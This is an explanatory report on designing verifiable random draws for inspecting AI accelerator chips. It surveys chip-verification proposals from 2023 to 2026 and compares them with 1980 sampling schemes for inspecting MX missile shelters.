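# Choosing AI chips for inspection by a random draw that both sides can check

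## What a fair draw of chips has to guarantee

AI companies train and run large models on accelerators, processors built for the arithmetic that neural networks need, and a single data center may hold many thousands of them. Researchers and governments have proposed rules about these chips, such as requiring anyone who trains a model above a certain size to report it, or requiring chips sold to one country to stay there. The *operator* is the company or state that holds the chips. The *inspector*, perhaps a domestic regulator or a foreign treaty partner, checks the chips for compliance with these rules.

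An inspector would look at the chip itself and at records of its use. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed firmware that logs a fingerprint of the model in a chip's memory at random moments. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes records made outside the chip, by devices that log a random sample of the traffic between servers and by sensors that measure power draw. NVIDIA already offers software that keeps simpler records, monitoring usage, configuration and errors across a data center's chips. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company now intends to require "neoclouds" (firms that rent out AI computing) outside the United States to use it. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines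 attached*.

Inspectors cannot physically check every chip, because for each one someone has to compare the serial number with the one requested, read the log and look for signs of tampering. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), on-site inspection is feasible today, but it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The inspector therefore examines a sample, and the reliability of the inspection depends heavily on who chooses it.

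If the operator helps choose the chips, the inspector can complain that it saw only what the operator wanted it to see. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Supermicro with conspiring to divert AI servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. One defendant allegedly helped manage access during audits and arranged for a "friendly" auditor, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Supermicro is not a defendant. One of the three, a contractor, has pleaded guilty to four counts, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*.

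If the inspector picks freely, the operator can object to the risk of *targeting*, which means steering inspections toward chosen items for reasons other than the agreed rule. For example, an inspector could keep returning to the racks that hold a company's most valuable model and call each visit routine. Even an honest inspector cannot show that it picked blindly.

### Six requirements

A *draw* uses a random value to choose which chips to inspect from a *register*, a numbered list of chips. Suppose a register lists ten chips, numbered 0 to 9. The operator used chips 3 and 7 for an unreported training run, and the records of either chip would show it. The inspector will examine two chips. Of the 45 possible pairs, 17 contain chip 3, chip 7 or both, so a fair draw catches the operator with probability 17/45, about 0.38.

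That figure assumes, first, **a register fixed before the draw**. If the operator hands over its list only after the draw has picked positions 3 and 5, it will put clean chips in those positions. An inspector who can edit the list after the draw can move a chip they are curious about into position 3.

Fixing a list does not make it complete, and if the operator never entered chips 3 and 7, no draw will select them. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026) accept this limit of their protocol in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, because a sample is evidence about the items on the list and other evidence has to show that nothing was left out. For chips, that evidence might come from a physical count matched against unique identifiers, one of the procedures in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). It might also come from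 a central registry of serial numbers and owners, which Avellar and Grunewald (2026) propose for the US export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*.

The draw must also be **unpredictable**. If an inspector chose chips by the day of the month, so that a visit on the 26th meant chips 2 and 6, an operator who knew the date could do its forbidden training on chips 3 and 7. Neither side should be able to predict the result while it can still change the register, and the operator should not be able to predict it while choosing which chips to misuse.

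A draw can be impossible to predict and still favour some chips, so **freedom from bias** is a separate requirement. Any two chips must be equally likely to be chosen, whatever either side does. Suppose the two sides choose among ten chips, numbered 0 to 9, by rolling a fair sixteen-sided die numbered 0 to 15 and subtracting ten from any result above nine. Chips 0 to 5 will come up twice as often as chips 6 to 9, and an operator who knows the rule will move its unreported work to chips 6 to 9.

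A fair draw should also provide **proof afterwards**, so that each side can repeat the calculation later and get the same chips. If the inspector draws honestly but in private, an operator caught breaking the rules can still allege targeting, and no third party can settle the matter. Current proposals do not always provide this proof. Under one of Avellar and Grunewald's schemes, the agency or an accredited auditor generates a random list of chips and the owners must send those chips in, but no step lets an owner check that the list was random.

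*Lead time* is the interval between the operator learning which chips the draw picked and the inspector securing them. A fair procedure needs **a short lead time**, shorter than the time the operator needs to cheat. If the operator hears on Monday that the draw picked chips 3 and 8, and the inspector comes on Wednesday, a clean chip with a copied serial number can take the place of chip 3. The Supermicro case includes an allegation of this kind. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the defendants staged thousands of non-working replicas of servers that had already gone to China. Before a government inspection, two men allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the replicas and their boxes. (No draw would help an inspector who cannot tell a replica from a server,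 and Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to test that the equipment works.)

How quickly an owner must produce a chosen chip depends on the kind of cheating the deadline is meant to prevent. Avellar and Grunewald suggest giving an owner 24 to 48 hours to ship a requested chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office, which leaves little time to fetch it from another country. But two days would probably be plenty of time to alter a usage record kept in storage that the operator controls.

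Even a draw that passes all these tests can mislead if one side drew several times and chose which result to report, so the procedure must allow **no hidden redraws**. A *redraw* is any extra attempt that lets a party keep the result it prefers. An operator that draws in private, gets chips 3 and 8, then tries again and gets 0 and 5 can report only 0 and 5, which will pass every check. It can achieve the same thing by blaming a network fault after seeing 3 and 8 and asking to start over. Inspectors can also exploit redraws. A fair draw of two chips from ten includes chip 4 with probability 0.2, but an inspector who wants chip 4 can raise that to 0.67 by secretly drawing five times and announcing the draw it likes best.

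### From a random value to a list of chips

A few standard cryptographic tools cover much of this. A *hash function* such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of 256 bits, called the file's hash. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a very different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. An operator that publishes the hash of its register therefore can't swap in a different list later without being detected, because anyone can hash the new list and see that it doesn't match.

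A plain hash hides its contents badly when they are easy to guess. If an entry consists of a known serial number and either "training" or "idle", an inspector can hash both versions and see which one matches. The operator therefore adds a *salt*, a long random string that it keeps secret, before hashing. The published result is a *commitment*: it fixes the data without showing it. Karamuk and colleagues compute the commitment to item *i* as

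c_i = SHA-256(tag ‖ s_i ‖ h_i),

where h_i is the hash of the item, s_i is a salt of 32 bytes, the tag is a fixed label for the purpose of the hash, and ‖ means joining strings end to end. To open the commitment for one chip, the operator hands over that chip's salt and record, and the inspector repeats the calculation. The other records stay hidden. A commitment only prevents later changes, so a record that was false when the operator committed to it stays false.

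Once the operator has committed, both sides get a random value that neither controls. They might produce it together by *commit-reveal*, in which each side commits to a secret number before either reveals theirs, or take it from a *randomness beacon*, a service that publishes random values on a schedule. They hash this value together with the commitment to the whole register to get the *seed*, and a published formula computes the whole selection from the seed. Anyone who has the seed and the list can run the formula again.

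The formula has to turn one seed into many positions on the list. A computer hashes the seed with a counter (1, 2, 3 and so on) to get as many numbers as it needs. Suppose the register has 100,000 chips and each number has 17 bits, so it lies between 0 and 131,071. Dividing each number by 100,000 and keeping the remainder (the modulo operation) would favor positions 0 to 31,071, because each of them corresponds to two numbers and every other position to only one. This is *modulo bias*, the same fault as with the sixteen-sided die but on a larger scale. *Rejection sampling* removes it: the computer discards any number of 100,000 or more and takes the next. Karamuk and colleagues use 64-bit numbers, which would shrink the bias to about one part in 184 trillion for a list of this length, but they still use rejection sampling.

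The sample should also contain no chip twice. The protocol avoids repeats with a partial Fisher–Yates shuffle. For the ten-chip register, suppose the seed yields the numbers 13, 7, 11 and 1, each between 0 and 15.

- Ten chips remain, so only 0 to 9 count. The computer discards 13, accepts 7, and swaps chip 7 with the chip at the front of the list.
- Nine chips remain behind the front one, so only 0 to 8 count. The computer discards 11 and accepts 1. Counting from zero among the nine, that is chip 2, which it swaps into second place.

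The sample is chips 7 and 2, and the operator is caught. With uniform random numbers, every pair has a 1 in 45 chance of being drawn.

### A register of 100,000 chips

For a larger example, suppose the register holds 100,000 chips, 3,630 of them carry incriminating records, and the inspector draws 64. These figures match the scale of Shavit's estimate that an inspector would need about 771 samples a year, or 64 every thirty days, for a 90% chance of catching a large training run of one particular size among 100,000 chips.

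A single chip drawn at random is clean with probability 1 − 0.0363. The chance that the sample contains at least one incriminating chip is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − 0.0363)^64 ≈ 0.91.

The formula treats the 64 picks as independent. For 64 different chips the exact answer differs by less than 0.0001.

An operator that can predict the draw before it starts the unreported run can reduce P to zero by keeping the run off just 64 of the 100,000 chips. A long lead time between the draw and the inspection helps it almost as much. The average sample contains 64 × 0.0363, or about 2.3, incriminating chips, so an operator that learns the list in time has to deal with only two or three chips instead of 3,630. Bias in the draw helps it less, but with the 17-bit conversion and no rejection sampling, an operator that put all its unreported work on chips numbered above 31,071 would still raise its probability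 of escape from 0.09 to about 0.17.

Hidden redraws add up. Suppose the operator can secretly make *g* independent draws and keep the best. It fails only if every one of them hits an incriminating chip, which happens with probability P^g, so it escapes with probability

1 − P^g.

The operator's chance of escape is about 0.09 with one draw, 0.18 with two and 0.39 with five. With eight or more, the operator is more likely to escape than not. Extra draws raise the chance of escape more when the sample was weaker to begin with. In an example from Karamuk and colleagues, with ten bad items among 1,000 and a sample of 100, five hidden attempts raise it from 0.35 to 0.88.

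Each attempt takes little computing time. Changing the salts, reordering the list or adding a dummy item gives a new commitment, and so a new seed and a new sample. On a laptop, the authors' software salts and commits to 100,000 items in 200 milliseconds. Penalties would have to rise to offset the extra attempts. In the authors' simple model, a party that cares only about its average gain stays honest if the chance of detection is at least G/(G + R), where G is what it gains by escaping detection and R is what it loses when caught. When the chance of detection is P = 0.91, a loss of about a tenth of the gain is enough. Five hidden draws cut that chance to 0.61, and the loss then has to be roughly six times as large.

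An inspector that produces the seed alone needs more attempts to get a particular chip selected, because a fair draw of 64 chips includes any given chip with probability 0.00064. But the inspector could secretly run a thousand draws on a computer in minutes, and the probability that at least one of them includes the chip is about 0.47.

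## Proposals for inspecting AI chips, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, researchers have proposed random checks on AI chips in factories, in data centers and in transit between them. The proposals describe in some detail what an inspector should do with a chip once it is chosen, but say far less about how to choose it. Most leave the choice to the inspector and give the operator no way to check that it was random.

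### Requesting chips by serial number

Shavit set out the basic procedure in 2023. The inspector chooses a random sample of the operator's chips and requests them by serial number. The inspector can send someone to the site that holds a chosen chip, which may be cheaper if the site holds several chosen chips. Alternatively, the operator can remove the storage drives and ship the chip to a neutral inspection site. Shavit expects shipping to appeal to operators who don't want inspectors in their data centers.

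The inspector first compares the chip's serial number with the one it requested, which shows that the operator has produced the right chip and still owns it. It then reads the chip's log. Each fingerprint in the log (a hash of the model weights in memory) should match a training run the operator has reported. Finally, the inspector looks for damage. Shavit assumes that a determined operator could break a chip's security features, but most such attacks would leave marks that are very hard to hide.

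Shavit sets no deadline for producing a chip. The lack of a deadline matters less if, as he suggests, the hashes are stored in memory that only the chip's firmware can write to, because the operator can't easily edit them while the inspector is on the way.

An operator could also refuse to hand over a chip. Shavit compares this to refusing a financial audit and calls it "an indication of guilt". *Verifying International Agreements on AI* similarly suggests that inspectors could presume that an uncooperative party has broken the rules, or that a treaty could make refusal itself a violation. Without such a rule, an operator could withhold only the sampled chips that would incriminate it.

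But the rule also makes a fair draw more important. An inspector that wants to see inside a rack running a military system could put two of the rack's chips on its list and claim the list was random. The operator would then have to open the rack or look guilty.

Shavit does not say how the inspector should choose chips at random, or how it could show afterwards that the choice was random. He does explain that the firmware has to record the weights at random moments, because an operator that knew the schedule could swap in fake weights just before each recording. The choice of chips has to be unpredictable to the operator for the same reason.

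*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes a similar inspection under a hypothetical treaty. States would report the location and unique identifier of every cutting-edge AI chip to an international organization. Inspectors would arrive at a site at random times and at short notice, name a random sample of the identifiers reported for that site, and check that the operator can produce those chips.

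An operator that has secretly sold a chip might say that it sent the chip to another site last week. Baker suggests requiring a site to keep each chip for a minimum period before shipping it. Inspectors would then always have enough chips still in their holding period to choose from, and the operator would have no excuse for failing to produce them.

Baker's inspectors would also count the chips in a server room and compare the identifiers of some of them with the register. This could reveal chips that the operator never registered, which a draw from the register cannot do. Other inspectors would watch the exits so that nobody could carry chips out before the count.

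### How many chips an inspector would need

One row of a table in Shavit's 2023 paper gives a figure of 771 samples a year for 100,000 chips, under a rule that limits training runs to 9.9 × 10^24 arithmetic operations (FLOP).

Logs from before a run reaches the limit prove nothing, since the operator could have stopped there. Shavit therefore considers a run that goes on to twice the limit and counts only the chips that do the second half. His reference chip is NVIDIA's H100, which he credits with 10^15 operations a second. At that speed the second half takes about 115,000 chip-days, so an operator that wants to finish it in thirty days needs about 3,820 chips. Each chip logs its memory once every ten days on average, which means that it makes at least one entry in thirty days with probability

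1 − e^(−3) ≈ 0.95.

This gives the 3,630 chips with incriminating records in the earlier example. Using fewer chips for longer barely helps the operator, because the inspector then has more chances to sample each one. Shavit estimates that it raises the probability of escaping detection by less than 5%.

The row is now mainly of historical interest, because the number of samples required depends heavily on how many chips there are and how fast they run. With ten million chips instead of 100,000, the same run would occupy a much smaller share of them, so the inspector would need about 77,200 samples a year. Faster chips also increase the number of samples required, because the run needs fewer chips.

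Shavit also estimated that in a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, this would need about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021 for checking nuclear facilities. Baker assumed a world with 2.5 billion chips and estimated 58,000 inspections a year if a serious violation requires 100,000 chips, or 580,000 if it requires 10,000.

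Both authors treat the world's chips as one large pool here. Shavit explains that an inspector might have to do this because a government could make several companies each lend a few chips to a forbidden training run, and an inspector who sampled only one company would probably miss it.

### Random return requests

Avellar and Grunewald want to know whether exported chips are still in the country that the United States approved. In a report of August 2026, which they republished as a paper in September, they propose that owners send in chips at random. The scheme has four steps:

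1. The Bureau of Industry and Security creates a central registry of serial numbers and owners.
2. The Bureau or an accredited auditor generates a random list of serial numbers.
3. The owner of each listed chip receives a formal request to ship it to a US embassy or similar office within 24 to 48 hours. The Bureau could insist on an established carrier such as FedEx or DHL.
4. Staff compare the chip's identifiers with export and inventory records, and the Bureau sends the chip back.

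A late or missing chip, or one with signs of tampering, would lead to an investigation or an on-site audit.

The first step may be the hardest. The Bureau already holds export license applications and export filings, but these show the total an owner has ever received, not what is in a building today. Its general record-keeping rules don't require owners to keep inventory logs, although one class of approved data centers must keep them and report twice a year. A registry that included chips resold from one foreign country to another would also need help from resellers and foreign governments, some of which may refuse.

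Avellar and Grunewald argue that the burden on owners would be small. They cite a study of 1,056 NVIDIA chips at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications, where staff replaced about 0.45% of the chips a year because of hardware and memory failures. Data centers therefore already know how to replace chips, and they expect return requests to add only a small fraction to this work. The Bureau could also lend owners chips from a reserve while theirs are away.

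Whether the fraction is small depends on how much diversion the Bureau wants to detect and how many chips the owner has. Suppose an owner of 100,000 chips has smuggled 5% of them abroad. A random sample of 45 has a 90% chance of including at least one missing chip, and this owner would replace about 450 chips a year anyway. If the owner has smuggled only 1%, the Bureau needs to request 230 chips for the same chance. If an owner of 1,000 chips has smuggled 5% of them, the Bureau needs to request about 44, roughly ten times the number the owner normally replaces in a year.

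The embassies would need secure storage and staff who can recognize fakes, such as the dummy servers in the Supermicro case. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of smuggling, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

Avellar and Grunewald also describe a check that gives the company much less notice. An employee carries a camera through the data center while an auditor watches live and gives directions, which can include showing a random sample of chips by serial number. The company has already submitted its inventory, so it can't change the list to suit the draw, and it has only moments to produce each chip. Unpredictable directions also make it harder to substitute an AI-generated video. Avellar and Grunewald still rate these walkthroughs as less effective than return requests, and they warn that a company can stage or manipulate video more easily than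 a physical visit.

### Random samples in the factory

Checks in a data center assume that the chip's own logs and security features work as intended, so several proposals add random sampling at the factory. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that inspectors examine a sample of chips, possibly midway through production, to check that they contain the agreed mechanisms. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that inspectors compare "a small number of randomly selected fabricated chips" with the intended design.

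Aarne and Petrie (2025) give a more detailed proposal in *Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", or FlexHEGs. A FlexHEG device pairs an AI chip with a second processor that can prove to outsiders what the chip has done, or stop it from breaking agreed rules. To catch faulty devices that an attacker might try to slip into production, they propose extensive tests on a random sample of perhaps 1 in 1,000 finished devices. Testers would check that each device behaves as it should and disables itself when someone tampers with it, then compare detailed images of the chip with its design.

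If an attacker has compromised 1,000 devices, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 0.63.

(A footnote in the report mislabels this formula as the chance that the sample includes no compromised devices.) Aarne and Petrie describe this as a 63% chance of catching the batch, which assumes that the tests always find the fault. The chance falls to under 10% with 100 compromised devices and to 0.1% with one. This is a serious weakness because, as Aarne and Petrie note, an attacker who wants to smuggle out a powerful model may need only one compromised device.

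They therefore use randomness in two more places. Processors from each production line would go at random to different testing facilities, and each customer would receive as random a mixture of devices as possible. An attacker who had compromised a batch would then be unable to arrange to buy all of it. For example, if 1,000 devices in a million are faulty, a customer who buys 10,000 will get about ten faulty ones.

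An attacker who controlled the random assignment could undo this protection. Aarne and Petrie list corrupting "the randomization process" among the steps a successful attack would need. In their account of production, they do not explain who would run that process or how the participating states could check it.

Operators might also need a random sample of their own. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes attaching monitoring devices to AI chips, and an operator would want to be sure that these devices contain no hidden equipment for spying or sabotage. The operator could scan the devices and take apart a random sample of them, but would then have to worry that the inspector will influence which devices are chosen.

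### Who draws, and what either side could prove

The table compares the main proposals.

| Proposal | Who draws | From which list | When the operator learns the result | Proof that the draw was random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit: chip inspections | The inspector | A directory of chip owners, based on supply-chain records | When the inspector requests the chip; no deadline | None specified |
| Baker: checks for missing chips | Inspectors | Identifiers that the state has reported for the site | At a short-notice inspection | None specified |
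| Aarne and Petrie: factory tests | Not stated; an international body, member states or both oversee production | Finished devices | Not stated | None specified, though the oversight procedure would be public |
| *Verifying International Agreements on AI*: tracing chips from factory to destruction | The inspector | Declared locations and owners | Not stated | None specified |
| Avellar and Grunewald: return requests | The Bureau or an accredited auditor | The Bureau's registry | When the request arrives, with 24 to 48 hours to ship | None specified |
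| Avellar and Grunewald: video walkthroughs | The auditor | Serial numbers that the company has sent in | During the live video | None specified |

None of these descriptions includes a joint draw, in which both sides contribute to the random value, or a record that would let the operator repeat the calculation. They describe the chip register in more detail. Shavit wants a directory that every operator and inspector trusts. It would start with the number of chips leaving each factory and follow every chip to its final owner, so an operator could not shorten the list by omitting chips from its own declaration.

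Aarne and Petrie describe something close to a joint procedure in another part of their design. If two blocs of countries distrust each other's hardware, each could supply its own security processor, and the device would lock whenever the two processors disagreed. Neither bloc would have to trust the other's processor. A commit-reveal draw uses a similar idea. If both sides open their commitments, the seed is random as long as at least one side chose its number at random. Aarne and Petrie do not apply this idea to their random samples.

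*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) explicitly mentions joint randomness, but for a related problem. It describes a gateway for data-center traffic that uses "coin-flip protocols for random number generation where needed". Karamuk and colleagues offer a provable draw for samples of private data, although they did not design it for chips.

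Other proposals call for checking every chip, which leaves no sample to dispute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, calls for continuous on-site verification of all chip use at declared sites. Where that can't give enough assurance, operators would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors or approved devices would keep confirming that they stay off. States might find this permanent presence much harder to accept than occasional visits.

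US legislators have also considered requiring a check on every exported chip. The Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed unanimously in March 2026, would make the Secretary of Commerce require location verification for advanced AI chips sold abroad. According to Avellar and Grunewald, one technique that would qualify measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a server at a known place. A slow answer may mean that the chip is far away. The method cannot locate a chip in transit or unplugged in a warehouse, and an owner with very fast network connections could make a distant chip look close. A random return request can apply to a chip in a warehouse, so the two methods could support each other.

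### Why a private list may be enough at home

A random list generated in private is often enough for an agency that enforces its own country's rules. In Avellar and Grunewald's scheme, the Bureau has to keep the list unpredictable, but it has less need to convince owners that the list was random. The Bureau could choose sites for inspection based on risk and past compliance, so it would be allowed to single out a suspicious owner.

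A company that suspects harassment can usually complain to a court or to its legislature, and an unfair request would only make it lose the use of a few chips for several days. Regulators can also get cooperation in other ways, since, as Shavit points out, they can impose civil and criminal penalties and require companies to keep records. Many owners of exported chips are foreign, so American courts and politicians protect them less, but they still have a reason to cooperate if the United States makes returning randomly chosen chips a condition of the sale.

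Rival states have no court that both would obey. The inspector's government may want to know where the other side keeps its best models, and the operator may have its country's intelligence services helping it to cheat. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* separates commercial opponents from nation-states because nation-states call for much stronger safeguards. It also finds that the hardware most useful for verifying a treaty, such as tamper-resistant meters on the chip, is the least mature. A joint draw is easier to provide because it needs only ordinary computers and published software.

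The private list causes the most trouble when an operator refuses an inspection. A log of a forbidden training run is evidence no matter how the inspector chose the chip. But if a state withholds a chip and says that the inspector is fishing for military secrets, other countries have to decide whom to believe. If the draw were provable, they could at least check that the published rule selected that chip, instead of having to take the inspector's word before treating the refusal as a sign of guilt.

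States might also distrust the machine that produces the random numbers. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, was a method for generating random numbers.

A neutral inspectorate would remove some of this suspicion. Baker's imagined treaty relies on an international organization, and Aarne and Petrie suggest an international body with staff from the member states. Each state would still have to trust that body's employees and computers to run the draw fairly, unless the procedure let the state check the result itself.

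Avellar and Grunewald hope that export checks will test methods that could later support international agreements. Most of their return scheme could carry over, but a joint draw would have to replace the Bureau's private list in the second step.

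## Drawing numbered balls to inspect missile shelters, 1980

Decades before anyone proposed inspecting AI chips, American analysts looked for a draw that two hostile states could both accept. In the late 1970s the US Air Force was developing a new intercontinental missile, the MX, and feared that increasingly accurate Soviet warheads could destroy it in an ordinary silo. It therefore planned to hide the missiles among many more shelters. By 1981 the plan called for 200 missiles and 4,600 shelters, according to *MX Missile Basing* (1981), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) for the US Congress. As long as Soviet forces did not know which shelters were occupied, they would have to hit every shelter to be sure of destroying every missile.

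The same secrecy made the missiles hard to count. In June 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union had signed SALT II, a treaty limiting strategic weapons, but neither had ratified it. *Arms Control Considerations and MX Basing Options*, a chapter of the same study, warns that a country with thousands of spare shelters, and the roads and crews to serve them, might be tempted to add missiles in secret. The other side could then find them especially hard to detect. American planners had their own reasons to want effective checks, since they had to design each one with a future Soviet system in mind.

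In March 1980 the Institute for Defense Analyses, which did research for the Department of Defense, compared three ways of inspecting a sample of missile shelters. Its study, *A Comparison of the Characteristics of Three Sampling Schemes* (Berinati and Henry, 1980), assumed 4,000 shelters, 200 legal missiles and between 20 and 200 illegal ones. The United States was the operator, which the study called the "deployer". The inspector, presumably the Soviet Union, would open between 20 and 100 shelters.

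Opening shelters at random would not be enough. One shelter in 20 holds a legal missile, and an illegal missile looks exactly the same, so finding a missile does not prove a violation. It also reveals the missile's location to the inspector's country, which could target it until the operator moves it.

### TRW Method II

J. M. Gorman of TRW, a company that helped the Air Force manage the MX program, presented a solution in April 1979. It uses numbered balls, as in a lottery:

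1. The operator, the inspector and a neutral party check a complete set of 4,000 balls, numbered to match the shelters.
2. The neutral draws the balls one at a time and puts each inside a two-piece cover. The cover has a different number, which a wrapper hides.
3. The operator's sensor reads both numbers, and the operator records in a secret table which cover contains which ball.
4. The parties mix the wrapped balls in a hopper.
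5. The neutral draws all the balls again and takes off the wrappers, which exposes the cover numbers.
6. The operator uses its table to find the 200 balls that stand for its legal missiles. It removes them, destroys them immediately and declares that the shelters on the other 3,800 balls are empty.
7. A random drawing picks the agreed number of balls from the 3,800.
8. The parties open the covers of those balls and read the shelter numbers. The inspector visits those shelters.
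9. The parties destroy the remaining balls without opening them.

(The scanned copy of the study has the neutral unwrap 2,000 balls in the fifth step, but the 200 that the operator removes and the 3,800 that remain add up to 4,000.)

The first step fixes the register, and the sixth fixes the operator's declaration. The operator has to choose the 200 balls it removes before it knows which shelters the inspector will visit. If it has 320 missiles, 120 of the balls it leaves behind stand for shelters that hold missiles. It can't remove those as well, because everyone can count the balls it takes out. The drawing in step 7 then randomly selects the shelters to inspect. A missile in any of them proves a violation, because the operator has just declared that shelter empty.

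Because of the covers, the inspector may see the operator destroy cover 1,712 but doesn't know which shelter it stood for. The wrappers and the hopper seem meant to stop the neutral, who handles the bare balls, from learning which cover each ball went into. In his notes, Gorman allows shortcuts in the mixing "if perfect memories ruled out", which suggests he worried that someone would remember the order. The remaining balls have to be destroyed because anyone who opened them all could find the 200 legal missiles by elimination.

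A cover therefore serves the same purpose as a salted hash, which anyone can check years later, but only people who watched the balls from start to finish have reason to trust the covers. Once the parties have destroyed the balls, neither side can prove to an outsider that the draw was fair.

An AI company might like a similar right to withdraw a fixed number of chips before a draw, without saying which ones or why. Such a right is safer for missiles than for chips, because the treaty limits how many missiles the operator may have, and the 200 that escape inspection are legal by definition. A chip that escapes inspection could have been used for an unreported training run. A small allowance would still do little harm if the run needs many chips. In the earlier example of 100,000 chips, 3,630 of them with incriminating records, withdrawing 200 of the incriminating chips would lower the chance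 of detection with 64 inspections only from about 0.91 to 0.89.

### The chance of finding an extra missile

Suppose the operator has 120 illegal missiles and the inspector opens 20 shelters. The first ball drawn stands for an empty shelter with probability 3,680/3,800. If it does, 3,679 of the remaining 3,799 balls stand for empty shelters, and so on. The chance that at least one of the 20 shelters contains a missile is

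P = 1 − (3680/3800) × (3679/3799) × … × (3661/3781) ≈ 0.47.

The same formula gives the other figures in this table.

| Illegal missiles | 20 shelters inspected | 100 shelters inspected |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| 120 | 0.47 | 0.96 |
| 200 | 0.66 | more than 0.99 |

Berinati and Henry thought that inspecting 100 shelters would probably be tolerable. It would almost certainly expose 200 extra missiles, which they considered a potent force whose owner might well be ready to start a war. They were less satisfied with the chance of finding at least one of 20 extra missiles, and suggested that whether it was acceptable might depend on how often inspections took place. If the 20 missiles stayed in place through four separate inspections of 100 shelters each, that chance would rise to about 0.88.

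### Schultis 2

W. J. Schultis of the Institute for Defense Analyses had proposed a different scheme in March 1979. A neutral party again starts with 4,000 numbered balls, but draws them in 200 random sets of 20 and shows the operator which shelters are in each set. The operator states how many missiles each set contains, but not which shelters they are in. The inspector then sorts the sets by the declared number of missiles, chooses one to five sets, and opens all 20 shelters in each.

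Here the operator makes its declaration after the random draw, and the inspector then freely chooses a set. The inspector can base that choice on the operator's claim that a set is empty, but apparently not on where the set's shelters are, because the neutral party shows the shelter numbers only to the operator.

The operator's declarations must add up to 200 missiles, so an operator with 320 has to lie about some sets. The table shows how many sets of each kind a random draw should produce, and one way the operator could lie about them. With 320 missiles, there would also be a few sets with five or more.

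| Number of sets with | No missiles | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected with 200 missiles | 71 | 76 | 38 | 12 | 3 |
| Expected with 320 missiles | 37 | 67 | 54 | 28 | 10 |
| A false declaration | 52 | 96 | 52 | 0 | 0 |

The obvious lie is to declare what an honest operator would expect to find, including 71 empty sets. Only 37 sets are actually empty, so an inspector who opens one of the 71 catches the operator with probability 1 − 37/71, or 0.479. Apart from rounding, this is the same chance as in TRW Method II for 20 shelters. Opening a set declared to have one missile is a worse choice for the inspector, because it catches the operator with probability 1 − 67/76, or 0.118.

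The operator can do better by declaring fewer empty sets and more sets with one missile, as in the last row. The inspector's chance of detecting the lie is then 1 − 37/52, or 0.288, by inspecting a set declared empty, and 1 − 67/96, or 0.302, by inspecting a set declared to have one missile. Sets declared to have two missiles are no use to the inspector, because the operator has more than enough real ones to show. This false declaration lowers the chance of detection from 0.479 to about 0.30.

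But the inspector can compare the whole declaration with what an honest operator would probably report. Berinati and Henry simulated 200,000 random sets to estimate how much the number of empty sets varies. With 20 illegal missiles, the best lie they found requires 67 empty sets, which could easily happen by chance. With 40 it requires 63, and an honest deployment would produce that few only about 4% of the time. With 60 it requires 59, and the chance falls to 0.4%. They concluded that the operator has little opportunity to use this lie unless it has about 20 illegal missiles or fewer.

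With 120 illegal missiles, the false declaration must have 52 empty sets. By the same kind of estimate, the chance that an honest deployment would have so few empty sets is below 1 in 10,000. The declaration is even less believable because it has no sets of three or four missiles, while an honest one should have about 15.

An improbable declaration isn't proof of cheating, however, because honest operators would sometimes report 63 empty sets. A treaty would have to specify what the inspector could do after such a report. Berinati and Henry also admit that the operator might find a better lie than the one they considered.

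### What the schemes took for granted

The study considers only how an operator might respond to a draw that works as described, and explicitly does not investigate ways of "thwarting the random selection" of shelters. When it reports that no cheating strategy is known against TRW Method II, it means that no false declaration helps the operator. It does not rule out marked balls or a bribed neutral party.

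Both schemes depend heavily on the neutral party, and the study names no candidate for the role. In TRW Method II, a neutral party who linked balls to covers could tell the inspector where all 200 legal missiles were. One working for the operator could memorize a few cover numbers and avoid them in the second drawing, when the wrappers are already off. The description omits who makes that drawing and whether anyone rewraps the balls first. A commit-reveal draw does not require either side to trust a third party to choose honestly.

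TRW Method II also requires the operator's representative to have a master list of missile locations, the information the shelters were supposed to protect. Schultis 2 needs a system that can report how many missiles are in any set of 20 shelters. Someone with enough queries could locate every missile, although Berinati and Henry thought it might be possible to design the system to prevent this.

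The third scheme, by H. F. Cooper of R&D Associates, needs no list. It assumes that each group of 20 neighboring shelters has one legal missile. The inspector opens one shelter in each of several groups and searches further wherever it finds a missile. This scheme has a lower chance of detection. With 40 illegal missiles and about 19 shelters opened, one version catches the operator with probability 0.15, compared with 0.18 for TRW Method II.

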